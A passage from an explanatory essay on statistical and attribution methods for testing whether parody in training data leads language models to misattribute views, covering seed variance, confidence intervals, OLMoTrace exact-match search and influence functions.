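Subtracting the neutral model's error from the parody model's error cancels out the true share, but only if the errors keep their signs. If the neutral model's estimate were three points too low and the parody model's three points too high, a comparison that ignored signs would find no effect, even though parody had moved the estimate by six points.

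As an example with invented results, suppose the parody model attributes a view to Corvaners in 13.5% of 1,000 answers and the neutral model does so in 5% of 1,000. The effect is 8.5 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.135 × 0.865 / 1,000 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0128,

and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 2.5 points either way, or roughly 6 to 11.

That interval assumes 1,000 independent answers. If they came from 20 questions asked 50 times each, answers to the same question would resemble each other. With a correlation of 0.1 between them, the variance would be 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9 times as large, and the interval would grow to about 6 points either way. Adding new questions therefore narrows the interval more than repeating the same ones.

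More importantly, the interval applies only to these two models. Training starts from random numbers and shuffles the documents, so a second run with a different seed produces a different model. Another 100,000 answers from the same two models would not show how much the result depends on the seed.

Results can vary widely between training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), repeating the same finetuning with different seeds gave results that varied roughly twice as much as ordinary sampling error would suggest. The variation also depends on the task. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance in accuracy of 18.22 across five seeds on one language task and 0.07 on another. Pretraining may be steadier. In *PolyPythias* (2025), 50 pretraining runs of small models mostly behaved consistently, with a few outliers.

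Even within one experiment, some effects are stable across random seeds and others are not. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports the effect of adding a preliminary stage of artificial text to training, using three seeds. The average gain on general tests was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On a grammar test, the change ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a single run could have shown either a loss or a gain. It is not known whether parody's effect on misattribution would be stable across seeds.

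Suppose five pairs of runs give effects of 4, 6, 9, 11.5 and 12 points. The average is still 8.5, but the standard deviation is about 3.5, and with only five pairs the 95% interval extends about 4.3 points either side of the average. It covers both the variation between runs and the sampling error within each run. The two models in a pair should start from the same random numbers and see the sincere posts in the same order, to keep the interval narrow.

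### Tracing an answer to its source

Training experiments are expensive, so it would help to be able to trace a suspicious answer back to the training text that led to it. Researchers can attempt this only with models whose training data is public. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that takes about 4.5 seconds to search all 4.6 trillion tokens used to train Olmo 2 for exact matches with an answer.

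The tool uses an index that sorts every position in the training text by the words that follow it, as a dictionary sorts its entries. The tool finds the longest stretches of the answer that also occur in the training data, then keeps those made of the rarest combinations of words. For an answer of 458 tokens, the average length in the researchers' test, it keeps 23 stretches. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by how many keywords they share with the conversation. If Olmo said that cyclists consider red lights "a form of oppression", a user could look for that phrase, open the matching page and often see its web address. The address might show that the page came from a satirical site.

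But a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer, as Liu and colleagues warn. The model may have learned the idea from thousands of other pages and happened to use the same words as this one. Nor does a match show that the page is a parody, since a sincere post could contain the same sentence. Failing to find a match doesn't rule out a parody's influence either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace struggled to trace longer pieces of code with renamed variables, because every changed name interrupts the match. Models trained on false stories about the Australian bushfires often repeated the story without its exact details. If a model repeats a parody that loosely, an exact search could easily miss it.

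Influence functions address cause more directly. They estimate how a model's prediction would change if training had left out a particular document. For a training document z and an answer z′, the score is

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text, and ∇L measures how the loss changes as each of the model's internal numbers changes. A document scores highly if learning it changes those numbers in a way that also makes the answer more probable. H describes how the loss curves around the trained model. Computing H exactly is impossible for a large model, so researchers approximate it.

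Sindlinger and colleagues tested three of these approximations by training models with and without certain material, then checking whether the scores picked out the material that mattered. For one simple grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained it. For facts, the highest share was 35%. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as France without Paris. A search for the source of "cyclists scorn red lights" might return ordinary pages about cyclists.

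Earlier results came from comparing a correct sentence with an incorrect one. A researcher studying parody could similarly compare "Cyclists think red lights are optional" with "Motorists think red lights are optional", and look for training documents that push a model towards the first sentence over the second. This should filter out text that is only about traffic lights, but it would not separate parodies from sincere complaints about cyclists.

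Other studies also give reasons to be cautious about influence scores. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), which used an 8-billion-parameter model, a plain keyword search was better than influence scores at finding documents that state a fact. The documents that state a fact are not always the ones that influence the model's answer. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers changed the training data. Influence functions also estimate the effect of one document at a time. If 5,000 parodies all make the same joke, removing any one of them would change almost nothing, so each could get a low score even if together they produced the stereotype.

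The experiment with Corvane could test these tools, because the researchers would know exactly which documents mention the knot-tying exam. With real web text, they would have to remove the documents that a tool identifies, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes. This kind of check took about 5,700 GPU-hours for *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar.
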